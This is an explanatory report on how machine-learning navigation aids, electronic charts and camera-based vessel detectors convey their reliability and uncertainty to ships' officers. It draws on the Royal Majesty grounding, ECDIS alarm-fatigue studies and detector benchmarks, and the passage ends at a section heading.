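# How machine-learning navigation aids convey their capabilities, limitations and uncertainty to ships' officers

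## What these aids do and what the officer needs to know about them

Machine-learning navigation aids are shipboard equipment or software that inform or advise the person navigating a ship, and whose behaviour is partly learned from examples instead of set by a programmer's rules. Some detect other vessels in camera images. Others predict where those vessels will go, or recommend a turn or a change of speed to avoid a collision. Officers use them alongside radar, satellite receivers and electronic charts. On a crewed ship, an officer still decides, often within minutes, whether to act on what the aid shows. To decide well, the officer needs some idea of how good the aid is and how far to trust it at that moment.

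### The officer's duties and the familiar sources

The officer of the watch is the officer on duty in charge of a ship's navigation. The standards for the job come from the STCW Code, the international code on seafarers' training and watchkeeping. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) reproduces the relevant chapter in its information document *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013). Under the Code, the officer represents the ship's master and is "primarily responsible at all times" for safe navigation and for obeying the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. The officer keeps that responsibility when the master comes to the bridge, until the master expressly takes it over. The officer must also be thoroughly familiar with every electronic aid on board, "including their capabilities and limitations". That duty makes no exception for aids that learn from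 data, and officers can meet it only if somebody can state what those aids' limitations are.

The COLREGs date from 1972 and contain 41 rules, according to *COLREG*, an overview from the International Maritime Organization. Rule 5, as printed in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*, requires every vessel to keep a lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means appropriate" to the circumstances, so as to appraise the situation and the risk of collision fully. An officer who watches only a camera system certainly falls short of this rule, and one who ignores a working system arguably does too.

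Under Rule 7, an officer who has any doubt about whether a risk of collision exists must assume that it does. The rule also forbids assumptions based on scanty information, "especially scanty radar information". Uncertainty therefore changes what the law requires of the officer. An aid that displays another ship's course as a clean line, without showing how uncertain the estimate is, can hide doubt that should lead the officer to assume a risk of collision.

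Besides the view from the window, officers have three main sources of information on surrounding traffic and their own position. Radar measures the distance and direction of objects from their echoes, and a tracking function calculates their course and speed from successive echoes. The automatic identification system (AIS) receives other ships' radio broadcasts of their identity, position, course and speed. The electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS) plots the ship's own position on an official chart and raises an alarm near shallow water. Each has known weaknesses. According to the British guidance notice *MGN 379 (M+F) Amendment 1*, updated in January 2024, radar tracking can take up to three minutes to reach full accuracy. Many small craft carry no AIS, crews mistype data they enter by hand, and British policy forbids relying on AIS alone to avoid a collision.

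The officer, or the radar, uses course and speed to calculate the closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance there will be between two ships if both keep their course and speed. Suppose a ship is heading north at 12 knots (nautical miles an hour), and a second ship, 5 miles east and 5 miles north of it, is heading west at 10 knots. The second ship crosses the first ship's track after half an hour, when the first has travelled 6 miles and is a mile past the crossing point. The ships are closest slightly earlier, after 27 minutes, when they are about 0.64 miles apart. In general, if r is the other ship's position relative to one's own and v is its relative velocity, the closest approach comes at time t = −(r·v)/|v|², and the CPA is the length of r + vt. In this example, r is (5, 5) and v is (−10, −12), with east and north as positive.

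If the second ship's real speed is 12 knots, both ships reach the crossing point after 25 minutes and the CPA is zero. The second ship stays due north-east of the first the whole time, and Rule 7 tells officers to treat a steady compass bearing as a risk of collision. A two-knot error in the estimated speed therefore makes a collision look like a pass at more than half a mile. *MGN 379* asks watchkeepers to treat the apparent precision of digital readouts with caution because, at close quarters, the true CPA may be near zero while the radar shows a larger one.

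### Cameras, track predictors and manoeuvre advisers

The most common machine-learning aids on the bridge use cameras. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods. A neural network trained on labelled pictures draws a box around every object it detects in each video frame and assigns it a class, such as ship or buoy. It usually attaches a confidence score, a number for how likely the output is to be right. A tracking program then links the boxes from frame to frame, using each object's appearance and expected motion. These aids may pick up a small boat that has a weak radar echo and no AIS. But a camera has little ability to measure distance or speed directly, so many systems combine it with radar or AIS data.

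Track predictors address a weakness in the CPA calculation, which is valid only while both ships keep their course and speed. If a ferry always turns at a certain buoy, a model trained on recorded traffic can forecast the turn before it begins. In *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships*, Murray, Rødseth and colleagues (2022) list forecasting a vessel's path among the uses of neural networks, but warn that these forecasts carry significant uncertainty because people do not always behave as expected.

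A manoeuvre adviser recommends a change of course or speed to avoid a collision. In the trial manoeuvre, an older, related radar function, the officer proposes a turn and the radar calculates the result. IMO's *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Radar Equipment* (2004) requires that function on ships of 10,000 gross tonnage and above. With an adviser, the program proposes the manoeuvre. A typical adviser generates many candidate changes of course and speed, computes the passing distance for each, discards those that break the COLREGs as the programmer has encoded them, and ranks the rest by how much time or distance they add.

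None of those steps needs machine learning. Many advisers are optimisers that follow written rules, and the learned part is in the cameras and predictors that supply the traffic picture. In other designs, the adviser itself is trained. Murray and colleagues, who write about autonomous ships with human operators in reserve, favour using learned models mostly for detection and classification, which are fairly constrained tasks. Collision avoidance is less constrained because the COLREGs generally cover two ships at a time and appeal to "good seamanship", so what officers do in a crowded strait depends a good deal on their own preferences.

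The officer needs to know which part of the aid is learned because that part fails differently from the rest. Anyone with the documentation can check a written rule, but an optimiser can apply its rules correctly to wrong information. If the camera misses a yacht, the adviser may recommend turning towards it, and inspecting the adviser's rules will not show why.

### Why a learned aid is harder to describe than a radar

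IMO sets numerical minimum standards for radar performance. In clear conditions, with the antenna 15 metres above the sea, an X-band set (the higher-frequency of the two standard types) must detect a 10-metre boat without a radar reflector at 3.4 nautical miles. Detection means the boat shows in at least 8 of 10 scans. Rain and waves shorten that range, and the manufacturer must state in the user manual by how much, for light rain of 4 millimetres an hour, heavy rain of 16, two sea states and combinations of these. Actual ranges still vary with the atmosphere and with the target's material and angle, but these are physical causes that an engineer can name beforehand and an officer can often judge from the bridge.

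The equivalent table is hard to write for a learned aid. Murray and colleagues attribute this to the training data: developers can measure performance in situations like those in the data, but cannot guarantee it in all others. The data often contain many pictures of a few common ship types and few of the rest, and some carry wrong labels. Testing on a fixed set of cases does not provide that guarantee either, because real traffic does not follow the same distribution as the test pictures. Performance also changes over the model's life, for instance after retraining, so a description that was accurate at installation may become outdated.

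A result reported in Liu and colleagues' survey shows how much training data matter. Bakht and colleagues assembled 182 maritime videos with about 150,000 labelled frames and ran 14 leading tracking programs on them. General-purpose trackers did worse on these scenes than elsewhere, and further training on maritime material helped. The gap arose because the programs had learned from other kinds of pictures, not because of the cameras or the weather.

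Haze is one known cause of failure. In the usual model, which the survey gives, each point g in a hazy picture is a mixture, g = f·t + A(1 − t), where f is the clear scene, A is the light scattered by the air and t is the share of the scene's light that gets through. When t falls to 0.2, featureless scattered light makes up four fifths of the weighting. Developers use the same formula to make artificial hazy pictures for training, so two camera systems with identical lenses can behave differently in the same haze if their training sets differ. A manual can list haze, rain, glare and darkness, but not the unusual hull or harbour lighting that nobody thought to include.

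The model's inner workings are of little help to the officer either. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) attribute the opacity of neural networks to their many interconnected parameters and to possible biases from incomplete or skewed training data. An officer who sees the model miss one object cannot easily work out which others it will miss.

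### Capability, limitation and present uncertainty

What an officer needs to hear about an aid falls into three messages.

Capability is what the aid does and how well it does it on average. An example is the radar figure for detecting a 10-metre boat at 3.4 miles in 8 scans out of 10 in clear conditions. For a camera system, the equivalent would be the share of vessels of a given size that it detects at a given distance.

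An aid's limitations are the conditions in which it does not work, or works much worse. Liu and colleagues list rain, snow, haze, low light and glare as conditions that interfere with ordinary cameras. Designers sometimes use such a list to define an operational envelope, the conditions in which they have designed and tested the aid to work.

Present uncertainty is the uncertainty in the aid's current output for a particular object or position. Satellite receivers have long displayed it as a "dilution" figure, which reflects how the angles between the satellites in view affect the accuracy of a position. *MGN 379* rates values of 2 to 5 as good, while above 10 the position is only a rough estimate and the officer should consider discarding it. The confidence score on a camera detection looks similar, but the officer can use it in the same way only if it is calibrated, meaning that outputs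 marked 80 per cent are right about 80 per cent of the time. Even a calibrated score gives no information about boats the camera has missed, because the aid scores only what it detects.

A true statement about an aid can mislead an officer who needs a different kind of information. Suppose a camera system detects 95 per cent of vessels in testing. If nine tenths of the test cases came from daylight, where it found 99 per cent, then it found only 59 per cent at night. The average is correct but useless to the officer on the midnight watch. A warning of "reduced performance in darkness" would be better, but it would not help the officer judge whether a speck on the screen is a fishing boat or a reflection. A score for the speck would help with that, but it would not alert the officer to the vessels the system misses, which at night are about four in ten.

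### Trust, compliance, over-reliance and neglect

Trust is an attitude, the officer's belief that the aid will perform well enough to depend on, and researchers usually measure it by asking officers. Compliance is the behaviour of doing what the aid recommends, and they measure it by recording how the officer used the helm or engines. An officer with little trust in a manoeuvre adviser may still follow it because time is short, and one who trusts it completely may decline a turn because of a fishing fleet beyond the next headland. High trust scores on a questionnaire are therefore weak evidence of what officers do on watch.

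Over-reliance means accepting an aid's output when it is wrong or unfit for the situation, or no longer checking it. *MGN 379* refers to accidents caused primarily by dependence on a single electronic aid, or on electronic aids in general, instead of a proper visual lookout. Neglect, the opposite failure, means ignoring or switching off an aid that would have helped. *Bridge navigational safety and risk of collision*, a safety notice from the British Maritime and Coastguard Agency, lists aids and watch alarms that crews had muted or used incorrectly among the causes of incidents. Poor design can lead even conscientious people to neglect an aid. After enough needless alarms, a watchkeeper may silence the next one without looking, which *MGN 379* calls alarm fatigue.

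Officers should rely on an aid to the extent that it is reliable in the case at hand, and this is the sense in which Zhang and colleagues connect transparency with the calibration of trust. Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 encounters and an officer working alone is right in 85. An officer who always follows the aid gets 90 right. An officer who could always tell which of the two to believe would be wrong only when both were wrong, which would happen in 1.5 of every 100 encounters if their errors were unrelated. Most of the possible benefit therefore comes from knowing when to rely on the aid. Manufacturers have an interest in trusted products, and an aid that nobody trusts is wasted, but raising trust across the board does not give officers that knowledge.

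The calculation makes real bridges look better than they are, because the aid and the officer often make related errors. Fog obscures the view of both an ordinary camera and the officer, so radar is a much better check on the camera than a glance out of the window. Checking also takes time, so an officer who verifies every output gains little from the aid in a busy channel, where help is most valuable. In *Towards an understanding of the consequences of technology-driven decision support*, Aylward (2022) gathered data from 65 bridge officers and 16 operators of shore-based traffic services, and found gaps between the work that designers intend and the work as people do it. Designers should consider from the start how much checking an officer will really do at four in the morning.

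## Two older aids whose warnings failed: the Royal Majesty's satellite receiver and the electronic chart

The satellite receiver on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* and the electronic chart display (ECDIS) are older aids that follow written rules rather than using machine learning. They are relevant because accident investigators examined their failures in detail, including what the equipment displayed, what the officers did with it and which checks they left out. Nobody noticed the receiver's warning, and ECDIS gives so many warnings that officers often silence them without looking.

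### How the Royal Majesty drifted 17 miles off its track

The *Royal Majesty* left St. George's, Bermuda, for Boston just after noon on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 people on board. The 677-nautical-mile voyage normally took about 41 hours. At 22:25 the next evening the ship ran aground on Rose and Crown Shoal, 10 miles east of Nantucket Island and about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

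The ship took its position from a GPS receiver with an antenna on the roof of the bridge. The navigator tested the equipment in the half hour before departure and found nothing wrong. At about 12:30 he compared the GPS position with one from Loran-C, an independent system of land-based radio stations, and the two were within about a mile of each other.

About twenty minutes later the antenna cable came away from its connector. Investigators could time the fault because a recorder at the back of the bridge printed the course and speed supplied by the GPS. At 12:52 it began to print courses of 197° and 000° and a speed of 12.7 knots, although the ship was steering 333°. Correct readings returned at 13:09 for less than three minutes, then the false ones continued until the ship had reached Boston. The NTSB could not establish why the cable separated. It ran unprotected across a roof where people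 sometimes walked, and it had been painted over at least twice.

Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, advancing the last known position using the course from the gyrocompass and the speed from the ship's log. This method doesn't account for sideways drift from wind and current, so the error grows with time. The wind blew from the east-northeast at an average of 15.9 knots, which the NTSB estimated would create a current of 0.32 knots, or about 8 miles a day. Wind pressure on the ship's tall sides added to the drift. An error of 17 miles over 33 hours is an average drift of about half a knot, too slow for anyone on board to feel.

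### Why the warning reached nobody

The receiver signalled the change in four ways. It chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm. Its screen, 3 inches high and 3.5 inches wide, showed the letters SOL (no valid satellite solution) and DR (dead reckoning) for as long as the fault lasted. It changed a status code from valid to invalid in the data it sent to the autopilot. It also closed a switch meant for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

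The receiver stood in the chart room, behind the console where the officer of the watch spent most of the time, so the officers probably didn't hear the chirp. Every watch officer also testified that he had not seen the letters SOL and DR. This is harder to explain, because the officers knew what the letters meant and read the position off the same small screen once an hour to plot it on the chart.

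The autopilot did not react to the status code because two manufacturers had made different assumptions about the same data standard. Raytheon, which built the receiver, assumed that any equipment using its data would check the code. STN Atlas, which built the autopilot, expected a receiver that had lost its satellite signal to send blank fields, stop sending or repeat the same position, and did not program the autopilot to read the code. The standard had no agreed way for this type of receiver to report that it had switched to dead reckoning. The receiver kept sending changing positions labelled as GPS, and the autopilot kept steering by them.

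As a further safeguard, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if the receiver's position differed from it by more than 200 metres. This comparison works when a satellite fault makes the receiver's position jump. In this case, however, the receiver was also dead reckoning, using the same gyrocompass and speed log, so both positions drifted by the same amount and the difference between them stayed near zero. When the ship grounded, the accumulated drift was more than 150 times the alarm limit.

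The officers had also learned to depend on this alarm. Buildings or the ship's own superstructure had sometimes blocked the satellites and made the position jump about. The alarm usually sounded when that happened, so silence seemed to confirm that the position was good. The NTSB suggests that the crew had come to rely on the backup alarm and stopped looking at the primary indication, the letters on the receiver. Wiener and Curry, writing about aircraft in 1980, called this "primary/backup inversion". The NTSB's interpretation fits the testimony, and the system had worked well for more than three years.

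The map on the radar screen was also persuasive. It showed the planned track and the expected buoys, with the ship where it should be. The autopilot was steering to keep the reported position on the track, so the display would have shown this wherever the ship really was.

### The checks that would have exposed the error

The master required his officers to plot the ship's position on the chart every hour. They copied the coordinates from the GPS, so the plot always agreed with the map and was no check on the GPS itself.

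Comparison with Loran-C would have been a real test, and after the grounding Loran-C showed the ship's correct position. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with a steady drift, which would have put the ship some 14 miles off by 17:00. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking.

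A computer could have made the comparison, but the autopilot accepted only one receiver at a time. A limit of 200 metres would have been too small, because the two systems normally disagreed by half a mile to a mile near Bermuda. With a limit of two miles, the alarm would have sounded between two and six hours after the fault, more than a day before the ship grounded. This assumes a drift of half a knot and allows for a mile of ordinary disagreement in either direction.

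The echo sounder, which measures the depth of water under the ship, had an alarm that the officers normally set to 3 metres. Investigators found it still set to zero, as it usually was in harbour to stop it from sounding continuously. Set to 3 metres, it could have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

The remaining evidence was what the officers could see from the bridge. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar echo when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He could not identify the buoy as it passed because of glare from the setting sun, but he told the master that the ship had passed the expected one. The echo probably came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles further west.

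The second officer took over at 20:00 and reduced the radar range from 12 miles to 6, which kept Nantucket off the screen. From about 20:30 the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red ones, which were on Nantucket and are not generally visible from the traffic lanes. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing further. He never saw the next buoy, but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Shortly after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water ahead. Ten minutes later the ship veered. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar at the 12-mile range and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn, but the ship struck before the helmsman could respond.

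The NTSB listed the officers' over-reliance first in its statement of probable cause, along with the company's poor training and faults in the design of the bridge system and its procedures. The second officer's false report was a serious failing, but it also shows how an officer can explain away contrary evidence, in this case by assuming that the radar had missed the buoy, when a display gives a precise position with no sign that it may be wrong.

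The investigators asked manufacturers to build equipment that sounds critical alarms until somebody silences them and compares positions from independent receivers. They also called for failure modes and effects analysis, in which designers list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects. This would probably have revealed that a broken antenna cable could leave the whole system working from wrong positions without setting off a loud alarm.

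### When the satellite signal itself is false

The *Royal Majesty's* receiver detected that it had lost the satellites, but deliberate interference may leave a receiver with no such warning. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with radio noise, so the receiver loses its position, much as the *Royal Majesty's* did when the cable parted, and can raise an alarm. Spoofing replaces the signals with imitations. A receiver that accepts them calculates a false position and has no fault to display. Its status code remains valid, and the dilution figure may look good as well.

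Comparing the receiver's position with dead reckoning gives only partial protection. Whenever the receiver's position fell within the limit, the *Royal Majesty's* autopilot used it as the starting point for its next calculation. Suppose such an autopilot compares the positions once a minute, and a false signal shifts the receiver's position by 50 metres each minute. Every comparison passes the 200-metre limit, and after an hour the position is 3 kilometres out.

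A better check uses information that does not come from satellites. Officers can lay the radar image over the electronic chart and see whether the coastal echoes match the charted coastline. If they do not, the position or the chart is wrong. The check needs land or fixed marks within radar range, so it does not work in mid-ocean. AIS is a poor substitute because ships normally broadcast positions from their own satellite receivers, and a spoofer can mislead several ships in the same area. A camera system that takes other vessels' positions from AIS would have the same error.

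In their joint study of ECDIS, the British and Danish accident investigation agencies, MAIB and DMAIB, make no formal recommendations but see a strong case for revising the international rules to promote the radar overlay as a way to verify position. They found that some port inspectors still wanted to see positions plotted by hand. ECDIS is usually accurate and gives a warning when it loses the satellite signal, so cross-checks seldom reveal a discrepancy, and the agencies found that some officers consider them counterproductive. Only officers who had experienced chart errors or a loss of satellite positioning without warning fully appreciated the reason for checking.

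### Alarms that officers silence

A louder alarm would probably have prevented the *Royal Majesty* accident, but the electronic chart system, ECDIS, has plenty of loud alarms. During a passage, it checks for dangers ahead of the ship, out to a "look-ahead" distance that the officer can set. The officer also sets a safety contour, the depth line that divides safe from unsafe water. If the look-ahead crosses that line, ECDIS draws a red box around the hazard and sounds an alarm, according to Admiralty (2026), the British hydrographic office's chart brand. It also warns of departures from the planned track, approaching turns and isolated dangers.

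A series of groundings since 2008 prompted MAIB and DMAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS safety study* (2021). Between February and July 2018, investigators interviewed 155 ECDIS users and observed officers at work on 31 ships of various types in European waters. The method was good for learning what officers did and why, but could not show how common each habit was across the world's fleet.

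Officers were positive about ECDIS as a whole. They most valued the continuous display of the ship's position, because it saved them from plotting by hand. The alerts were their most common source of annoyance. Some officers left the alarm limits unset. Others muted the sound or, where the software did not allow that, physically disabled the sounder. Many accepted each alert without investigating it. In a joint statement in *Application and usability of ECDIS*, the heads of the two agencies, Hilduberg and Moll (2021), said that most operators disabled the alarms or ignored the alerts, and that a high rate of false alarms had eroded operators' confidence. The technical rules prohibit equipment from showing an unacknowledged alarm or warning without sound, according to *Silent mode of ECDIS*, a recommendation on the British government's website.

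Many of the needless alarms come from the safety contour. A chart contains only some depth lines. Suppose a ship needs 12 metres of water and the chart has lines at 10 and 20 metres. ECDIS has to use the 20-metre line, so it treats everything between 12 and 20 metres as unsafe. A ship in a channel 15 metres deep gets alarms although it has enough water. Officers told the investigators that they often could not set a meaningful contour, and some isolated dangers triggered alarms whatever the settings.

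Other alarms are correct but still useless. Seaways' *An alarming situation* describes a bridge team during pilotage, when a local pilot guides the ship in or out of port. Ships often leave the planned track at this stage for good reasons, and each departure can trigger an alarm. The team attended to alarms instead of watching traffic and the ship's position.

Pilots see this on many different ships. *Results of a Survey on Bridge Alert Management* (2026), from the International Maritime Pilots' Association (IMPA), reports 632 responses. Of these pilots, 89 per cent regarded more than 70 per cent of alerts as unnecessary, and 72 per cent reported that more than 70 per cent of alerts were silenced with no other action. About three quarters rated alerts ineffective for finding and correcting errors. The survey records the impressions of pilots who chose to answer, and IMPA plans to use it to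 press for changes at IMO. It covers only pilotage, where alerts are most frequent. Even so, a few badly configured ships are unlikely to explain such large majorities.

Silencing alarms without looking can be a reasonable response to this. Suppose ECDIS gives 60 alerts during a two-hour pilotage and one of them matters. Investigating each for 15 seconds would take 15 minutes of the officer's attention, which would be better spent looking out of the window. An officer who dismisses them all is right 59 times but misses the alert that matters, because it sounds the same as the others.

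The habit becomes more dangerous when the ship leaves the harbour. On a coastal passage at night, there may be only one officer on the bridge and few alerts, and each alert is then more likely to matter. MAIB and DMAIB list 15 groundings between 2008 and 2017 in which the set-up or use of ECDIS contributed. In eight, the audible alarm was off, muted, faulty or otherwise silent. One was the bulk carrier *Muros*, which grounded on Haisborough Sand, off eastern England, in December 2016. An officer had planned a revised route across the shallows and ignored the alerts from the automatic route check, and the audible alarm was off. The investigators chose these cases because ECDIS played a part in them, so they don't measure the risk of sailing with a muted alarm, but they do show that crews carry the practice into waters where they need the warning. The *Royal Majesty's* depth alarm, still at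 its harbour setting in the open sea, was an early example.

Crews treat other safeguards the same way. The bridge navigational watch alarm requires the officer to respond at intervals to show that someone is awake and able to act. MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023) reports that 20 of 81 investigations since 2009 involved a disabled watch alarm, a sole watchkeeper in darkness or poor visibility, or both. One contributing factor was that crews saw the alarm as an unnecessary nuisance.

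Poor understanding of the equipment adds to the problem. Another vessel, the *CFL Performer*, grounded on Haisborough Sand in 2008 with its safety contour set to 30 metres. According to West P&I's *The use of ECDIS alarms*, a marine insurer's guide, the alarm did not work because the crew had not activated the look-ahead. The master and officers had received no formal ECDIS training. Ten years later, British and Danish investigators still found that most users struggled to explain safety settings, alerts and sensor errors, and that few had formal training in recognising a malfunction. Some ships held drills, but usually as discussions, because masters were reluctant to disconnect equipment such as the GPS.

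These findings complicate the NTSB's advice to make critical alarms continuous. A continuous alarm would have been right for the *Royal Majesty's* receiver, but if the maker of every device on the bridge adds one for each condition it considers critical, the result is the noise that pilots complain about. The designer has to decide which conditions justify interrupting the officer, and that depends on where the ship is and what the crew is doing. An off-track alarm may be vital on an ocean passage but worthless with a pilot on board. The same problem arises with learned monitors that call the officer, because they also produce false alerts.

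### Zones of confidence

The chart may be wrong even when the ship's position is correct and the alarms work. Some of its depths come from modern surveys that covered the whole seabed, and others from old surveys that left gaps. Electronic charts therefore divide the sea into zones of confidence, each rated for survey quality. According to a draft guide from the International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), the ratings apply to depths, contours and submerged rocks and reefs, but not to wharves, pipelines or navigation marks.

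There are five levels, from A1 (best) through A2, B and C to D (worst), and a category U for areas that nobody has assessed. Each level corresponds to limits on position error, depth error and seabed coverage. In category B, charted positions should be accurate to within 50 metres and depths to within 1 metre plus 2 per cent of the depth. In category C, the limits are 500 metres for position and 2 metres plus 5 per cent of the depth for depth.

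The difference can decide whether a route is safe. Suppose a ship reaches 12 metres below the surface, and the chart shows a depth of 15 metres in both a category B area and a category C area. Ignoring tides and waves, the depth in category B could be wrong by 1.3 metres, leaving as little as 1.7 metres under the keel. In category C it could be wrong by 2.75 metres, leaving as little as 25 centimetres.

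ECDIS shows the ratings as groups of stars, from six for A1 down to two for D. Admiralty (2023) explains that the scheme avoids a single star because officers might mistake it for a rock symbol. Unassessed areas carry the letter U. The stars are on an optional overlay, as Maritime Mutual's *Voyage Planning and Chart Reliability* points out, so an officer who doesn't select it won't see them. The best-surveyed water also gets the most stars, although officers least need a warning there.

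Most officers do not use the ratings. An IHO questionnaire drew more than 550 replies, two thirds of them from mariners with over ten years' experience. Of those who used electronic charts, 77 per cent did not use the zones of confidence, but 75 per cent of mariners whose charts carried a diagram of the zones said they used it. The answers are self-reported, and the two groups may differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that whether officers use the ratings depends on how they are presented as well as on interest in survey quality.

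Officers who see the rating still have to decide how to act on it. IHO's survey report acknowledges that the current indicators depend heavily on mariners understanding what a survey date or a composite category means for safety. A category C rating, for example, does not tell an officer how far to stay from a shoal. Hydro International's *Safe Navigation with Uncertain Hydrographic Data* reports that mariners did not understand the rating system well, did not like it, and could not make adequate decisions with it. IHO's data quality working group therefore rejected the system for S-101, the next standard for electronic charts.

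Two of the groundings listed by MAIB and DMAIB show different ways the ratings can fail. The *Nova Cura* struck an inaccurately charted reef off Greece in 2016. Its master and navigator had judged the area to be category U, but the modern appearance of ECDIS obscured how unreliable the underlying survey was. The *Universal Durban* grounded in Indonesia in 2017, where the chart data were less accurate than the published category indicated, so an officer who read the rating correctly would still have been too confident.

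After IHO working groups decided to drop the stars from S-101, the Center for Coastal and Ocean Mapping at the University of New Hampshire invited professional mariners to compare possible replacements for showing depth uncertainty. Its survey asked for their informed opinions, which can identify a display that officers find clear. But to test a display's effect on safety, researchers would have to ask officers to plan the same passage with each design and measure how much water they leave under the keel.

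## Cameras that detect vessels: confidence scores and the Orca AI system

A camera system that detects vessels gives a new confidence score to every object it finds in every picture, whereas the zones of confidence on a chart change only when somebody surveys the seabed again.

### From picture to box

The detector, the neural network that draws the boxes, outputs a class and five numbers for each possible object in a picture. Two numbers give the position of the box's centre, two give its width and height, and the fifth is a score between 0 and 1 (Solano-Carrillo, Sattler and colleagues, *UTrack*, 2024).

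The network proposes far more boxes than there are objects. Several boxes usually cover the same ship. Many programs therefore keep the highest-scoring box and delete those that overlap it heavily, a step called non-maximum suppression. Many weak candidates still remain. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) ran a widely used detector on 21,831 road pictures, kept every box with a score of at least 0.001, and were left with 3.34 million boxes, or about 153 per picture.

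A display that showed every box would be unreadable, so the program shows only those whose scores reach a threshold. Liang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *WUTDet*, compared 20 detectors on pictures of ships, and the default thresholds ranged from 0.25 to 0.60. A speck that scores 0.4 would appear at the lowest of these settings but not at the highest. Scores from different programs are not directly comparable, however, so a high threshold does not prove that a program is strict.

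### Missed vessels and false alarms

Precision is the share of boxes on the screen that contain a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that get a box. Suppose 200 vessels pass a camera and the system draws 190 boxes, 180 of them on vessels and 10 on waves or reflections. Its precision is 180/190, or about 95 per cent, and its recall is 180/200, or 90 per cent.

A real detector at Ayia Napa Marina in Cyprus comes very close to these figures. Romanov, Hadjipieris and Dimitriou (2026), in *Frame-to-Panorama Localization and Context-Aware Sampling for Scene-Specific Ship Detection*, trained it on daylight pictures from one camera about 100 metres above the water and tested it on other pictures from the same camera. Detecting vessels from a ship is harder, because the camera rolls with the ship, has to work at night and faces a different background every day.

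With a lower threshold, the system finds more vessels but also raises more false alarms. In the example, a lower setting might find 192 of the 200 vessels but put 64 false boxes on the screen instead of 10. Recall would rise to 96 per cent and precision would fall to 75 per cent. The officer would see 12 more vessels and 54 more false alarms, or four and a half extra false alarms for each extra vessel.

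Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Taylor and colleagues turn this judgement into a rule. Let λ be the number of false alarms that the user would accept to avoid one miss, and let p be the probability that a box contains a real object. Showing the box produces 1 − p false alarms on average. Hiding it produces p misses on average, which are as bad as λp false alarms. The program should therefore show the box when 1 − p is no greater than λp, which means when p is at least 1/(1 + λ). A user who would accept four false alarms to avoid a miss should see every box with a probability of at least 20 per cent. For a user who would accept 19, the threshold is 5 per cent.

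The same detector can therefore need different thresholds for different jobs. *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026), a study of satellite pictures, reports vessel detection at a threshold of 0.30 to balance misses against false alarms. It uses a lower threshold to decide which pictures to keep, because missing a vessel matters more at that step. On a ship's bridge, the balance would differ between a quiet ocean passage and a crowded harbour. A threshold low enough to catch nearly everything could also produce needless alerts, as ECDIS does.

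Darkness and bad weather worsen the trade-off between missed objects and false alarms. Taylor and colleagues set a confidence threshold on clear daytime road pictures that kept average misses within 20 per cent. At night, the detector missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at the same threshold. When they lowered it until night-time misses were back within 20 per cent, the detector produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per picture, depending on the weather. Between 11 and 18 per cent of objects had no matching box even at the lowest score the researchers kept, so no threshold could recover them. The figures would differ at sea, but any detector has objects that it misses at every setting.

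A system that switched thresholds to suit the weather would first have to identify the weather. The programs that Taylor and colleagues used to estimate it from camera images could not reliably detect fog.

### Small boats, rain and unfamiliar waters

Liang and colleagues provide the evidence closest to conditions on a ship. They collected 100,576 pictures, containing 381,378 labelled ships, from vessels under way off Zhoushan in eastern China. A camera on a 35-metre port supply vessel took most of the pictures over three months.

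They rated each detector by average precision, which combines precision at every level of recall into one number. They averaged this number over ten increasingly strict requirements for how closely the detector's box must fit the ship. The final score runs from 0 to 100 but is not the percentage of ships found. The best detector scored 71.8 overall, 88.4 on ships covering more than 96 × 96 pixels, and 56.7 on those smaller than 32 × 32.

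Many vessels that matter to an officer are smaller than that on the screen. In a camera picture 1,920 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees of the horizon, a 10-metre boat seen from the side at one nautical mile is about 10 pixels long. At 3.4 miles, the distance at which a radar must detect such a boat in clear conditions, it is 3 pixels long. Many detectors also shrink the picture so they can analyse it faster. One program in the comparison scored 3.7 on small ships with pictures 640 pixels wide and 34.5 with pictures about twice as wide, but the wider pictures slowed it from about eight pictures a second to three. Small boats are the hardest for detectors to find, yet a camera is most useful for finding those that have a weak radar echo and no AIS.

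Of the conditions Liang and colleagues compared, rain reduced the best detector's score the most, from 71.9 in normal conditions to 65.5. Glare reduced it to 70.7, while the score in fog and low light was slightly higher than normal, at 72.9.

The result for fog offers only limited reassurance, because the researchers removed badly blurred pictures and annotators could label only the ships they could see. A ship that fog hides completely has no label, so the test does not count it as a miss. The researchers also discarded pictures without ships, so the test does not measure how often a detector raises false alarms over an empty sea.

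Unfamiliar surroundings had a much larger effect than rain. Liang and colleagues built a second test from 3,276 pictures from their own collection and two others. The best detector's score fell from 71.8 to 46.3. On large ships it fell from 88.4 to 49.6, so distance was not the only cause. Different labelling habits may explain part of the drop. But the second test included some familiar pictures, so the drop on the unfamiliar ones was probably greater than the average drop.

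The Cyprus detector missed some vessels in extreme sun glare, as a person might. It also missed some larger vessels of kinds absent from its training pictures, and some ships that filled half the picture or more and ran off its edge. These latter failures would surprise an officer who judged the detector by human eyesight and expected it to find a large, close ship most easily.

### When a score of 0.9 means 75 per cent

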